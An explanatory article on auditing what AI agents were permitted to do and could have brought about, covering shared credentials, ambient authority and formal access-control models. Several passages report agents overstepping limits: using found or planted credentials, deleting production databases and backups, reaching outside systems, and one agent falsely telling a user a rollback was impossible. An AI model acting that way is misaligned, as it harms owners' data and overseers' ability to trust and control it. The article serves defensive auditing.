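# Auditing What an AI Agent Was Able to Do: Permissions, Authority and Shared Credentials

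## The question an auditor asks and the terms it needs

An AI agent is a language model run in a loop with tools, so that its outputs cause actions in other systems. A tool is any program the model can call, such as a shell, a browser, a database client or a payment service. When an agent causes harm or does something unexpected, an auditor has to work out what happened. The auditor may be a security engineer at the company that ran the agent or an outside investigator. Much of the job is ordinary incident investigation, which means collecting records, putting them in order and looking for where things went wrong.

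Agents add a difficulty because they choose their own steps. A misconfigured payroll program makes the same mistake every month. An agent that meets an obstacle may look for a way round it, using whatever passwords and connections it finds, and on another night it may find different ones. What it did on one occasion is therefore a poor guide to what it could have done, and the auditor has to ask about both. There are four questions:

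1. What did the agent do?
2. What was it permitted to do?
3. What could it have brought about?
4. What was it meant to do?

In a tidy system these questions have nearly the same answers, which is probably why people conflate them. Published audit schemes tend to leave out what the agent could have brought about. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) lists five questions for the auditor: what happened, in what context, whether it complied with policy, who was responsible, and whether the evidence can be trusted. All five concern actions that took place. The questions in *Towards Security-Auditable LLM Agents* (2026) trace a risk from its point of entry to its "realized impact", so they also concern what happened. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) comes closer to covering what an agent could have done. It recommends that incident reports list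 the actions each tool makes possible, whether or not the agent took them, and that developers record how the agent got access to the tool.

### Four agents and one account

Suppose a small company runs four agents. The ticket agent sorts support requests, the billing agent keeps customer records up to date, the report agent reads the company's data and compiles figures, and the release agent publishes new versions of the website. All four share one service account (an account for programs rather than people). The account can read and write the tickets and customers tables, and it can read a storage bucket (a cloud provider's equivalent of a shared folder). The bucket holds a deployment key that can start build jobs, and those jobs can change the live site. One night the log shows 200 requests by the account between 02:00 and 03:00, 40 of which changed customer records.

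The service account is a principal, meaning the identity a system uses to decide whether to allow a request. Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), whose vocabulary is still in use, describes the principal as "the unit of accountability in a computer system". It uses the term "protection group" for a principal that several individuals share. The company's account is a protection group whose members are programs. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026), on incident reporting for agents, recommends documenting whether an agent acted with a particular user's permissions or as a separate non-human identity. The company's agents fit neither description well, because they share one non-human identity.

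A credential is a password, key or token that lets its holder act as a principal or use a grant. The deployment key and the secret the agents use to log in to the service account are both credentials. A grant is a record of who may do what to which object, under which conditions and until when. "The service account may read the bucket" is a very simple grant, with no condition or end date. A policy is a set of rules that a system uses to decide on requests, and several policies may apply to the same request.

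The two most important records are the audit log and the transcript. An audit log is a service's own record of the requests it received and its decision on each. A transcript comes from the agent's side and contains the agent's instructions, reasoning, tool calls and tool results. Ezell and colleagues use the term "activity log" for a fuller version of the transcript that also includes the inputs and outputs of the surrounding software. The 200 requests appear in an audit log under the service account's name, and no entry names an agent.

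Suppose a transcript shows that the report agent did change customer records, making all 40 changes. It was permitted, through the account, to change any row in either table and to read any file in the bucket. It could also have changed the live site by taking the key from the bucket and starting a build job, although no rule gives the service account access to the site. It was meant only to read and compile figures. If the transcript instead shows that the billing agent made the 40 changes, they may be part of its normal nightly work, and the audit log would be the same in both cases.

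In *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database*, Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu (2026) deliberately created a gap of this kind. In one arm of their experiment, agents built on small open-weight models worked under an identity restricted to handling the data itself. The experimenters had planted the login of a superuser, an account without those restrictions, in an application table. In 24 of 4,032 trials (0.6%), the agent read that login and used it, mostly to change the database's structure, which its own identity could not do. The models seldom came across the login, but Qwen3.5-9B used it in 20 of the 70 trials in which it saw it, and Gemma-4-12B in 4 of 34. Kaya and colleagues made this count after seeing their data and label it as exploratory, so the rates are rough. The other 4,008 trials are just as interesting to an auditor, because the login was in the same table even though no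 agent used it.

An agent can also do what the user asked by means it was not meant to use. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) describes a case in which the user asks for a code branch and a pull request (a proposal to merge the code). The agent's own GitHub token fails, so it searches for another, finds a colleague's personal token in a file that says not to share it, and uses that to open the pull request. GitHub accepted the token, so the request was permitted by GitHub's rules. The scoring rubric still rates the episode as severe, even though the action was benign, the user had asked for exactly that, and the agent admitted it afterwards. That seems right for judging conduct, but establishing what else the colleague's token would have allowed is a separate inquiry that needs different evidence.

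### What "capability" can mean

Writers on AI and computer security already use "capability", the natural word for what an agent could have done, to mean other things. In its technical report on the July 2026 intrusion into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, OpenAI describes tests of a model's "underlying cyber capabilities", meaning what the model can work out and carry out. Saltzer and Schroeder called a capability "an unforgeable ticket", which the system accepts as proof that whoever presents it has a right of access to the object named on it. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) explains how far one mistake can spread by an agent's "effective capabilities", which include credentials, file permissions, network routes, delegated tokens and services that will act for the agent. This last sense concerns the effects within an agent's reach.

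Skill is what the model can work out and carry out. A capability token is an unforgeable reference that names an object and authorises stated operations on it. Authority is every effect an agent can cause, directly or through other programs, people and credentials it can reach. Permission is narrower, covering only the operations on an object that the access rules let a principal perform directly. This distinction between permission and authority comes from *Paradigm Regained*, a 2003 paper on access control by Miller and Shapiro.

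In everyday use, "authority" can also mean entitlement. *From Reactive Containment to Proactive Assurance* (Raftari, 2026) discusses tests in which Google's Gemini got into the systems of three real organisations, twice with passwords or keys it had found in public repositories. Raftari uses the everyday sense when he remarks that the availability of a credential "did not confer authority to use it". Gemini was not entitled to use the credentials, but it had authority in Miller and Shapiro's sense because they worked. Entitlement belongs under the question of what the agent was meant to do.

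In the company's case too, an agent's authority can exceed its skill. There is a route to the live site through starting a build job with a stolen key, though the model behind the ticket agent may be too weak to complete the steps correctly. If the company switches to a stronger model, the access rules stay the same but an agent becomes more likely to take that route. Kaya and colleagues found a similar gap in the one task they had designed to tempt agents towards the planted login. The agents never found the login in 288 trials. In 127 trials they guessed at administrator names instead, and the databases refused every attempt. An audit that measured authority by what those agents managed to do would have left out the superuser's rights, and a more thorough model might find the login and use them.

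An agent gets much of its authority from its surroundings rather than from anything it was given for the task. This is called ambient authority, and *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* warns that a list of the tools named in the prompt will miss it.

### Who needs to know what an agent could have done

The company has to decide, probably the next morning, which keys to replace. If its staff look only at the recorded requests, they will replace only the service account's secret. If they also check what the account could read, they will replace the deployment key too, unless they can show that nobody opened the file.

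How urgently a key needs replacing depends on what it can reach. *Keys on Doormats* (2026), a study of credentials exposed on public web pages, found GitHub tokens that reached no repositories and one that reached 3,496. Thirteen of the tokens could administer entire organisations. Responders therefore learn very little from knowing only that "a GitHub token" has leaked. In slides on preparing for AI incidents, Amazon Web Services (2026) advises customers to record the blast radius of every identity (how far damage done through it could spread) in advance and to have plans for revoking each one.

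Owners are often wrong about what an agent is permitted to do. Hackread's *Cursor AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* recounts an incident on 24 April 2026 at PocketOS, a software supplier to car rental firms. A coding agent ran into a credential mismatch during a routine task in a staging environment (a private copy for testing). It searched unrelated files and found a token for Railway, the company's hosting provider. PocketOS had created the token to manage web domains, but Railway let its holder do anything in the account. The agent used it to delete the production database and the backups stored beside it. The Daily WTF's *empty pockets* quotes the founder, Jer Crane, as writing that had the company known this, "we would never have stored it". The damage the agent could do depended on the permissions Railway enforced, not on what PocketOS staff believed the token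 allowed.

The next step is to notify the people affected. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) lists notification and revoking credentials among the steps that organisations should write out in advance. After the July intrusion, OpenAI found that its agents had used exposed credentials for four accounts on four outside services, and that they had only read from two of them. According to The Hacker News' *OpenAI Agent Used Exposed Credentials Across Four Services During Hugging Face Breach* (2026), OpenAI said it would keep notifying the service owners directly. An owner whose data was only read will see no damage and may never learn of the access unless told. The small company has the same problem with its customers. The 40 changes identify particular customers, but the account could read the whole customers table. Unless the log records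 which rows each request returned, the company cannot honestly tell the other customers that nobody read their records.

Data can also survive an agent's mistake by luck. Kaya and colleagues describe the PocketOS case together with two others. In July 2025 an agent on the coding platform Replit deleted a production database during a declared freeze and told the user that a rollback was impossible, but the platform's rollback restored the data. In February 2026 an agent at DataTalks.Club destroyed a database and its automated snapshots, and the data was restored a day later from a snapshot that Amazon's support staff held internally. Railway likewise recovered the PocketOS data from its own backups. In all three cases the instructions to the agent failed, and the data survived because the agent could not reach a backup or rollback. That was luck unless someone had planned for it to be out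 of the agent's reach. DataTalks.Club does not appear to have been relying on Amazon's internal snapshot, so its recovery was probably luck.

A mild outcome may also result from the agent stopping on its own. Google said that Gemini did so in all three of its cases. As Raftari points out, it stopped after it had gained access, so the stop cannot replace a check beforehand. An auditor would want to know what the agent would have encountered next if it had continued, but the public record on Gemini does not have enough detail to show this.

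### A lower bound and an upper bound

No auditor can list everything an agent could have done. It is possible to close in on the answer from both sides. Write $A$ for the agent's authority at the time, $D$ for the effects that reliable records attribute to it, and $G$ for all the effects that the grants allow once someone has followed every chain of them to its end. Then, under conditions that often fail,

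$$D \subseteq A \subseteq G.$$

The left-hand side is simple, because an agent that did something was able to do it. Recorded actions therefore give a lower bound on what an agent could do, provided the record is genuine and the actions belong to that agent. The 40 changes show that someone using the service account could change customer records, but not which of the four agents it was. Gaps in the record make $D$ smaller. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 evaluation sessions for cases in which its models had reached real systems, but the review omitted some sessions and missed another incident, from January, which came to light later. Raftari concludes that an audit is only as credible as its coverage. The review had understated what the models could do, but the incidents it had found were still real.

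For the right-hand side Miller and Shapiro supply the logic. Nobody can predict in general whether a program will come to have some permission, since that depends on how other programs behave, but a cautious calculation from the existing permissions can return a reliable "no" or a "maybe". *Bounded Agents* (2026) gives a formula of this sort for agents that delegate work to one another. The most that principal $p$ can damage is

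$$BR_{\max}(p) = R(S(p)) \cap \{\, r : \mathrm{blast}(r) \le \beta_{\max}(p) - \beta_{\mathrm{consumed}}(p) \,\}.$$

$R(S(p))$ is the set of resources within the principal's scope. Each resource $r$ has a damage score between 0 and 1, which the infrastructure assigns at deployment, and $\beta_{\max}(p)$ is a damage budget that the system draws down before every action. A resource is reachable only if it is in scope and its score does not exceed the remaining budget. If every delegation narrows both scope and budget, the resources a sub-agent can reach are a subset of those its parent can reach, and an attacker who takes over the sub-agent can do no more damage than that subset allows.

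Such a bound holds only if the grants are complete and the system enforces them. It also has to describe the right moment. A guide in SC Media distinguishes the authority an agent held at dispatch from the authority it held at the time of the incident. An article in Infosecurity Magazine notes that a least-privilege policy, which allows only the access a task needs, does not prove that the agent had least privilege at the time.

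Completeness is the harder condition because a forgotten grant makes the upper bound false, and the calculation doesn't reveal the error. A lost log entry only weakens the lower bound, which remains true. For example, the service account's own grants cover two tables and a bucket. An auditor who adds up those grants correctly but doesn't look inside the bucket will wrongly conclude that none of the four agents could have touched the live site.

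## Permission and authority: what an agent may do and what it can bring about

The ticket agent can reach the live site through a bucket, a key and a build job. In a company with two tables and one bucket, anyone can trace such a route by eye. An auditor with several hundred accounts and keys needs a method that finds every route, and needs to know when to trust its results.

### The access matrix

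Security researchers usually start from the access matrix, a table with a row for each subject and a column for each object. Each cell holds the rights that the subject has over the object, such as read or write. A subject is the smallest unit to which a system can give rights of its own. Miller (2006), in *Robust Composition*, a thesis on combining programs that may not trust one another, notes that this could be a single running program on one system and everything that runs under one user account on another. An object is anything to which separate rights apply, such as a file or a table. Here is the small company's matrix:

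| Subject | Tickets | Customers | Bucket | Build service | Live site |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Service account | read, write | read, write | read | none | none |
| Deployment key | none | none | none | start job | none |
| Build job | none | none | none | none | write |

The four agents have no rows of their own because they all act as the service account. The ticket agent therefore has the account's five direct permissions: to read and write tickets, read and write customers, and read the bucket. The deployment key has its own row because the build service treats everyone who presents the key as the same principal.

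*Protection in Operating Systems* (Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman, 1976) represents the state of such a system as a triple $(S, O, P)$. $S$ is the set of subjects and $O$ the set of objects, with $S \subseteq O$ because one program may have rights over another. $P[s,o]$ is the set of rights that subject $s$ has over object $o$. The auditor looks up one cell to find out whether the service account may write to the live site. Here $P[\text{account}, \text{site}] = \varnothing$, so it may not.

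That answer is correct about permission, but it leaves out authority, which Miller explains using the example of two users of one computer. Bob has no permission to write to the system's password file. Alice does, and she writes whatever text Bob asks her to write there. Bob therefore has authority to write to the file, although his cell for it in the matrix is empty. His authority depends partly on permissions the matrix records: Bob may talk to Alice, and Alice may write to the file. It also depends on Alice's habit of doing what Bob asks, which no access rule records.

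Bishop's 1988 report *The Sharing of Rights and Information in a Capability-Based Protection System* makes an earlier, related distinction between transferring rights and transferring information. If someone shows a user a document that the user has no right to open, the user gets the information without gaining the right to open the document. Miller applies the same distinction to effects of every kind.

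An agent's permissions also depend on which layer of the system an auditor examines. The database in the example has rules about tables and rows, while the support software built on it may have rules about closing tickets and issuing refunds. Two auditors who each examine a different layer will list different permissions for the same agent, and both lists may be right. The effects the agent can have on the world are the same either way, which is why Miller calls permission relative to a frame of reference and authority invariant.

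### Following the chains to their end

To work out authority from permissions, the auditor needs a list of links as well as the matrix. Each link records that an agent able to do certain things can therefore do another. The company has three links. Anyone who can read the bucket can obtain the deployment key, anyone who holds the key can start a build job, and anyone who can start a build job can change the live site.

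The calculation then goes in passes:

1. Start with the five direct permissions.
2. The agent can read the bucket, so add "hold the deployment key".
3. The agent can hold the key, so add "start a build job".
4. The agent can start a build job, so add "change the live site".
5. Go through the links once more. Nothing new appears, and the calculation stops with eight effects.

Write $G_0$ for the direct permissions and $L$ for the list of links. A link $(Q \Rightarrow e)$ means that an agent able to bring about everything in the set $Q$ can also bring about $e$. Then

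$$G_{n+1} = G_n \cup \{\, e : (Q \Rightarrow e) \in L \ \text{and}\ Q \subseteq G_n \,\}, \qquad G = \bigcup_{n} G_n.$$

Each pass adds every effect whose preconditions are already on the list, and the auditor repeats this until a pass adds nothing. The result is the upper bound $G$ of the previous section, called the closure of $G_0$ under the links. If there are finitely many effects, the calculation must stop, since every pass except the last adds at least one. Some links need more than one precondition. For example, if the build service accepted the key only from inside the company's network, $Q$ would contain both holding the key and having a connection to that network.

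The calculation never removes anything from the list, even though real access changes over time. If someone replaced the key at 02:30, the closure would still include the live site for an agent that opened the bucket at 02:45. That error is acceptable in an upper bound, and an auditor who knows when the key changed can run the calculation separately for the periods before and after the change.

The method depends on a complete list of links, and there is reason to think that such a list is possible. Miller works with systems in which programs can act on one another only through references that nobody can forge. A program in such a system can get a reference to something in only four ways: it held the reference from the beginning, it created the thing, its own creator supplied the reference, or another program that already held the reference passed it on. Miller sums this up as "only connectivity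 begets connectivity", meaning that two parts of the system with no chain of references between them can never become connected.

The company's system is less tidy because its deployment key is a string of characters. Anyone who learns the string can use it, whether they found it in the bucket, in an old email or on a public web page. Miller describes access to plain data as "knowledge limited rather than permission limited", and an ordinary password or key is plain data. The auditor therefore needs a link for every place that held a copy of the key, and the matrix doesn't show where those places are.

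### Why a list of permissions misleads

An investigator who asks the affected service for a list of everyone with access, without following the links, can miss people who were able to act on it indirectly. Miller and Shapiro discuss an earlier proposal of this kind by Karger and Herbert, who wanted to give a security officer investigating an incident a list of all subjects with access to the compromised object. Suppose Alice lets Bob use an object but wants to be able to stop him later. She gives him a small forwarding program that passes his requests to the object until she switches it off. Bob can now do to the object whatever the forwarder passes on, but the officer's list omits him because his only permission is to use the forwarder.

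Alice followed good security practice, and doing so hid Bob from the investigation. An agent that reaches a database through a gateway is hidden in the same way, because the database's own list will contain the gateway but not the agent.

Miller sorts the possible calculations by how hard they are and by whether an auditor can rely on a negative answer. He uses "topology" to mean the pattern of permissions, without any knowledge of how the programs behave.

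| What the auditor works out | How hard it is | Does a "no" rule out access? |
|---|---|---|
| Current permissions | Trivial | No |
| Permissions the subject will eventually gain | Intractable | No |
| Upper bound on those permissions from topology | Easy | No |
| Authority the subject will eventually have | Intractable | Yes |
| Upper bound on authority from topology | Easy | Yes |
| Upper bound on authority that also uses some known behaviour | Harder, often feasible | Yes |

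Every calculation confined to permissions fails in the last column, including the cautious one that looks into the future. In the company's case the account's own row will never contain the right to write to the live site, however long the auditor waits, because the build job does the writing. For authority the sets nest as

$$EA \subseteq BA \subseteq TA,$$

where $EA$ is eventual authority, $TA$ is the bound from topology, and $BA$ is the bound that also uses known behaviour. An effect missing from either bound is missing from $EA$ as well. Miller prefers $BA$ because $TA$ is so large that it would condemn many harmless arrangements. Alice's forwarder is an example. From topology alone it might hand Bob direct access to the object, which is precisely what she built it not to do.

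### Can a right ever reach a given subject?

The matrix has been fixed so far, but in most real systems users can change it, as when owners share files or administrators create accounts. The auditor may then need to determine whether some sequence of permitted changes could have given an agent a right it lacked at the start.

Harrison and colleagues gave this question its standard form. In their model, a system has a finite set of commands. Each command may first check that certain rights are present in certain cells. It then carries out a fixed series of primitive operations. The six primitive operations are entering or deleting a right in a cell, creating or destroying a subject, and creating or destroying an object. A typical command lets the owner of a file give a friend the right to read it. It checks for the right "own" in the owner's cell and enters "read" in the friend's.

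A command leaks a right $r$ if it can enter $r$ in a cell that did not already contain it. A starting configuration is unsafe for $r$ if some sequence of commands leads to such a leak, and safe otherwise. Leaks need not be bad, since every useful system lets people share things. Whether a configuration is safe becomes interesting when $r$ is a right that nobody should be able to pass on. This definition covers every cell, while an auditor usually asks about one subject and one object, but the narrower question is no easier in general.

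Harrison and colleagues proved that no algorithm can answer the safety question for every system and every starting configuration. They showed this by using an access matrix to simulate a Turing machine, a simple mathematical model of a computer. The machine has a head that moves along a tape of cells, reading and writing symbols according to fixed rules. Mathematicians had long known that no algorithm can determine, for every such machine, whether it will reach its final state.

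In the imitation, each cell of the tape becomes a subject, and each subject owns the next one, which keeps the cells in order. The symbol written in a cell becomes a right that the subject has over itself. The subject under the head also has a right over itself that stands for the machine's current state. Each move in the table becomes a command. Suppose the machine, in state $q$ and reading $X$, should write $Y$, change to state $p$ and move left. The command checks that the current subject has $q$ and $X$ over itself, deletes both, and enters $Y$ in their place. It then gives the subject on the left the right $p$ over itself. When the head moves past the last cell used so far, the command creates a new subject.

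The matrix now simulates the machine step by step, and the right that represents the final state appears only if the machine reaches that state. A general test for safety would therefore also determine whether any given Turing machine halts, which no general test can do.

The proof relies on commands that create subjects, because the tape has no fixed length. Without create commands, the matrix can take at most $2^{|R||S||O|}$ different forms, where $R$ is the set of rights, and a program could in principle check them all. The problem is then decidable but probably still takes exponential time in the worst case. Every real computer can hold only a limited number of objects, but this helps little for the same reason.

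Harrison and colleagues also showed that safety is decidable in mono-operational systems, where every command performs a single primitive operation. *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, by Tripunitara and Li, later corrected a mistake in part of the original argument, which had wrongly assumed that such systems are monotonic (roughly, that deletions can be ignored). The restriction is severe, because a mono-operational system cannot create a file and make its creator the owner in one command, as ordinary Unix does. According to lecture notes from Purdue University, *The Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Model*, Harrison and Ruzzo showed in 1978 that the general problem remains undecidable even when deletions are forbidden.

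### A model with a fast test

In the same year as the undecidability result, Jones, Lipton and Snyder (1976), in *A Linear time algorithm for deciding security*, took the opposite approach and fixed the rules in advance. Their work led to the take-grant model, which draws the system as a graph. Subjects and objects are points, and an arrow labelled with rights runs from whoever has the rights to the thing they apply to. Two rights are special, and four rules govern every change:

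- **Take:** if $x$ has the take right over $y$, then $x$ can acquire any right that $y$ has.
- **Grant:** if $x$ has the grant right over $y$, then $x$ can give $y$ any right that $x$ has.
- **Create:** a subject can create a new point and have any rights over it.
- **Remove:** a subject can give up rights that it has.

Under these rules, a program can decide whether $x$ could ever acquire a given right over $y$, and the time it takes is roughly proportional to the number of points and arrows in the graph. As Bishop notes, this holds even when subjects can create new objects without limit, an ability that the Turing machine construction relies on.

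The test is fast because it only has to look for certain kinds of path. If a take or grant arrow joins two subjects, in either direction, they can cooperate to pass rights both ways. Subjects joined this way form an island, and any right that one of them has is available to all. The program finds the islands and checks which are connected by suitable paths, called bridges. It then looks for a route from something that already has the right to $x$.

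The model partly fits the company. Reading the bucket works like a take right, because the bucket contains a key that can start build jobs. One application of the take rule gives the service account the right to start a job. Snyder (1980), in *Theft and Conspiracy in the Take-Grant Protection Model*, would count this as theft, which means a subject acquires a right without any original holder granting it. He also worked out the smallest number of subjects that must take part in a given transfer, which he called the conspiracy. Here that number is one. The number matters in an audit because an effect that one agent could have caused alone calls for a different response from one that needed three accounts to cooperate.

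At the last step the model's result is misleading. The build job has the right to write to the live site, but the account has no take right over the job, and starting a job does not transfer the job's rights. The test correctly shows that the account can never acquire permission to write to the site. That result is efficient to compute and provably correct, but an auditor who stopped there would not learn whether the account can change the site by starting the job. Bishop's report has a second set of rules for the flow of information, and an audit of effects needs something similar, such as the links in the closure calculation.

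The fixed rules also limit what the model can describe. A subject with the grant right over another can give it any right it holds, and no rule can make some rights transferable and others not. A Purdue doctoral thesis, *Practical Take-Grant Systems*, nevertheless concludes that with suitable extensions the model can help find security flaws in existing systems.

### What the undecidability result leaves open

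The theorem rules out a single test that works for every protection system. It also implies that some particular systems have no test of their own, because one system can imitate a Turing machine that runs every other. It does not imply that the system under investigation is one of them. Miller remarks that people often take the theorem to mean that nobody can ever calculate who might gain access to what, although researchers have proved at least three particular protection systems decidably safe. Harrison and colleagues had already warned against this reading. They compared their result with one about programming languages, where no algorithm can tell whether an arbitrary grammar is ambiguous, though people routinely prove that a particular grammar is not.

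Undecidability is clearly not a problem for the small company's system. Its service account cannot create accounts or change anybody's rights, so the agents could not have used it to alter the matrix, and the closure calculation determines what followed from the recorded grants. The section on reconstructing past permissions covers how far an auditor can do the same with a cloud provider's policies. In most audits, an incomplete list of links is probably a bigger obstacle than undecidability.

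### Behaviour, flaws and skill

Some links depend on what other programs do. A build job that always publishes the last version a person approved lets an agent with a stolen key republish that version, perhaps at a bad time. A job that publishes whatever files the caller supplies lets the agent put anything on the site. The two jobs can have identical rows in the matrix, so the auditor has to read each job's definition to tell them apart.

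Other agents are harder to reason about than build jobs. Suppose the release agent reads tickets about broken pages and publishes the corrections they ask for. The ticket agent can write to the tickets table, so it could change the site by filing a ticket, without a key. The release agent would then be doing for the ticket agent what Alice does for Bob. It may follow such a ticket one night and refuse the next. Miller's behavioural bound relies only on programs whose behaviour the analyst has good reason to trust, and a language model's past refusals are a weak reason. A cautious auditor would include the link unless something other than the model's own judgement blocks it.

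Miller and Shapiro explicitly leave out undiscovered flaws, since their analysis covers only what happens when programs work according to the rules. An auditor cannot leave them out. A bug that let the build service accept requests without a key would have given every agent that could contact the service a route to the live site, and the closure would not have shown that route. In the July 2026 intrusion, described in a later section, agents that were supposed to be isolated did reach the internet.

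When someone discovers a flaw, the auditor can add it as a new link and rerun the calculation. A new link can only add effects, so earlier findings that an agent could have done something still hold. The auditor only needs to recheck the findings that an agent could not have done something.

An agent's authority also depends on its skill, because some routes do not exist until somebody creates them. Suppose two models could each run the ticket agent with the same five permissions, and the build service has an undocumented flaw that takes expert work to exploit. If only one model can do that work, only that model has authority over the live site by this route. The same applies to guessing a password or persuading an employee to approve a request.

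An auditor should count the route through the key in the bucket for both models, because the route already exists and a weak model that usually fails to use it may succeed on the fiftieth attempt.

The definition has to take an agent's skill into account. If it counted every route that a perfect agent could take, it would be useless, because a key is only a number and any program can write down any number. An agent of unlimited skill could produce the deployment key, and every other key, without opening the bucket. Miller's model avoids this by limiting each program to what it "may feasibly know or compute". What is feasible for one language model may not be for another, so every claim that an agent could not have done something depends partly on a judgement about its skill.

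### Is authority too wide to audit?

A sceptical auditor will object that authority defined this broadly is unmanageable, whereas permissions are at least written down. If authority depends on other agents, employees who might be persuaded, undiscovered flaws and the model's ingenuity, then almost any agent with a network connection might have been able to do almost anything. A report that said so would be true, but it wouldn't help anyone decide which keys to replace.

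The complaint is fair if an auditor states authority outright, but it has much less force if the auditor states authority relative to a list of assumptions. The older literature already did this. Harrison and colleagues noticed that their safety test trivially returns "unsafe" whenever the owner of a file could share it. They advised removing the owner from the matrix before running the test, along with any other "reliable" subjects whom the owner trusts not to pass the right on. The result then holds on the assumption that none of these subjects passes it on.

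The list of effects can also be finite. In *AuthorityLens*, Chen, Jing and colleagues (2026) listed 599 outcomes that matter for security, such as deleting a file outside the working folder or reading a file of credentials. They examined which groups of participants could bring about each outcome under 13 configurations of three coding agents, OpenAI's Codex, Google's Gemini CLI and OpenCode. Participants included the agent, its user and any automated reviewer.

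The exercise found differences between settings that are not apparent from their names. OpenCode's Plan and Build modes allowed the same 537 outcomes. Plan mode stops the main agent from editing files with the built-in editing tool, but the agent could still run shell commands or delegate the work to other agents. Gemini CLI's Plan mode removes the shell, and it allowed 76 outcomes, compared with 552 in the default mode. Codex's Full Access mode added only two outcomes to the 597 available in its approval modes, but it let the agent bring about every outcome alone. In the approval modes, the agent had needed a reviewer's agreement for 279 of them.

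Chen and colleagues show that, at least for a declared set of outcomes, an auditor can measure something much closer to authority than a list of settings is. Their figures describe what the systems' rules allow, whether or not a particular model could find the route. The results cover only the 599 outcomes listed, so the choice of outcomes deserves as much scrutiny as the count.

For the small company, the auditor can state the finding about the live site in the same conditional form. Each row below assumes that the routes in the other rows were closed.

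| Assumption about that night | Could the ticket agent have changed the live site? |
|---|---|
| The bucket held no key, the release agent ignored tickets, and the build service had no unknown flaw | No |
| The bucket held the key, and build jobs published only approved versions | Yes, but only by republishing an approved version |
| The bucket held the key, and build jobs published whatever the caller supplied | Yes, with content of its choice |
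| The release agent acted on tickets | Yes, if the release agent went along with the request |
| The build service had an unknown flaw | Only if the model could find and exploit it |

The company can check most of these assumptions by looking up what the bucket contained, reading the definition of the build job and examining how the release agent handles tickets. The auditor should report the last row as unresolved, because nobody knows enough about the build service's software to answer "no".

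## Ambient authority and the missing record of what was available

The ticket agent's route to the live site starts with a key that nobody gave it. The agent could get the key only because the account it ran as could read the bucket. Such access is the ambient authority mentioned in the first section, and often nobody has written it down.

### What makes authority ambient

The usual example of ambient authority is a program opening a file. On Unix systems, including Linux, the program calls `open()` with the file's name and the kind of access it needs, such as reading. The operating system checks whether the file's permissions allow that access for the user the program is running as, then opens the file or returns an error. The program never presents a password or key, and it can't choose one to use, because `open()` has no parameter for one.

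Miller, Yee and Shapiro (2003) use this example in *Capability Myths Demolished* and define ambient authority as authority that is "exercised, but not selected, by its user". The program only needs to name an object and an operation. The system then decides whether to allow the request by looking up facts about the program, usually its identity and sometimes its location.

When `open()` succeeds, the operating system returns a file descriptor, a number that stands for the open file, and the program reads the file through it. The program can also pass the descriptor to a second program, which can then read the file even if it had no right to open it. Miller and colleagues class file descriptors as nearly, but not quite, the same as capability tokens.

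By this definition, the agent's access to the file in the bucket that held the deployment key was ambient. The key itself is not, because an agent that uses it has to select it and put it in a request. An auditor has to cover both the reading of the file and the use of the key. The build service can log that somebody presented the key, but the earlier reading of the file may have left no record.

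Many database clients and cloud command-line tools look for a stored credential and send it automatically, so an agent that types a one-line command can use a key it has never seen. When the company's agents use the service account, for example, they only name a table, and the database client logs in with the account's secret.

### Where an agent picks it up

An agent may draw on any of the sources below. The last column lists the evidence an auditor would need afterwards to show that the access existed, whether or not the agent used it.

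| Source | What it gives the agent | Evidence that it was available |
|---|---|---|
| The user account it runs under | Every file and program that the user may open | File permissions and group memberships at the time |
| Environment variables (settings a program inherits from whatever started it) | Passwords and keys placed there for other software | The start-up configuration, since the variables disappear when the program ends |
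| Key files on disk | Saved logins of command-line tools, tokens left in project files | A copy of the disk |
| Browser sessions | Any site where the user is logged in, because the browser attaches the login to each request | The browser's stored profile and the site's session records |
| Cloud metadata service (an address that a cloud machine can query about itself) | Temporary credentials for the role its owner attached to the machine | The record of which role the machine had |
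| Network position | Internal services that accept any request from inside the network | Firewall rules and each service's settings |
| Tool-server configuration | Every account that the connected tool servers log in to | The configuration file and the permissions of each login |

Environment variables can give an agent far more access than a small job needs. In October 2026 the hosting provider Railway disclosed that an outsider may have read variables belonging to its customers. The database company Prisma then told its customers to replace any connection string (a database's address and password in one line) that they had stored on Railway. Datta (2026), in *Railway's security incident*, explains that anyone with such a string can read and write the whole database, because Prisma offers no way to limit it to certain tables or to reading. An agent that inherits the string to look up one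 figure can therefore overwrite any data in the database.

Tool servers are programs that offer an agent a set of tools, such as searching a mailbox or running shell commands. *Security Like It's 1977* (2026), a blog post by the code-security software vendor Semgrep, describes the access of an agent with four such servers as the union of all four (filesystem ∪ database ∪ email ∪ shell). Each connection may be reasonable by itself, but together they allow an instruction hidden in an email to lead to a shell command if the model follows it, even though nobody who set up the email server meant to let people who send email run shell commands.

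### From ambient access to a missing list

The reason auditors so rarely find a ready-made account of what an agent could have done can be set out in five steps:

1. A request succeeds because of who or where the requester is.
2. The agent's reach is therefore the union of what every identity it can present, and every credential it can find, would allow.
3. The rules that decide this sit in many stores, and they change.
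4. Systems usually record access when somebody uses it, and seldom when it is merely available.
5. So nobody holds a list of what the agent could do.

Some of these claims are true in principle, while others only describe how people run computers now, which a company can change.

Step 1 is the definition of ambient authority. How much software works this way depends on habit, and Miller and colleagues name several operating systems and languages that don't. But a company can reduce ambient authority only so far while it still decides requests by identity. Zagidulin and Caballero (2026) argue in *Delegated Authority Evaluations*, a working-group draft from the Decentralized Identity Foundation, that passing on access through identities always involves some ambient authority.

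Step 2 is a matter of logic once step 1 is granted. Write $I$ for the identities the agent can present, $C$ for the credentials it can find, and $P(x)$ for what each of them allows. The union is

$$U = \bigcup_{x \in I \cup C} P(x).$$

If anything, this is too small, because it leaves out the chains of access that the closure calculation in the previous section follows. For that calculation, someone still has to specify the initial contents of $C$, and access rules don't show which files contain working keys.

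Within one organisation, step 3 is mostly a matter of habit. The small company's rules are spread over the database, the cloud provider's settings for the bucket, and the build service's list of accepted keys, but an administrator could copy them into one place every night. The step is much harder between organisations because a customer cannot normally export a supplier's rules.

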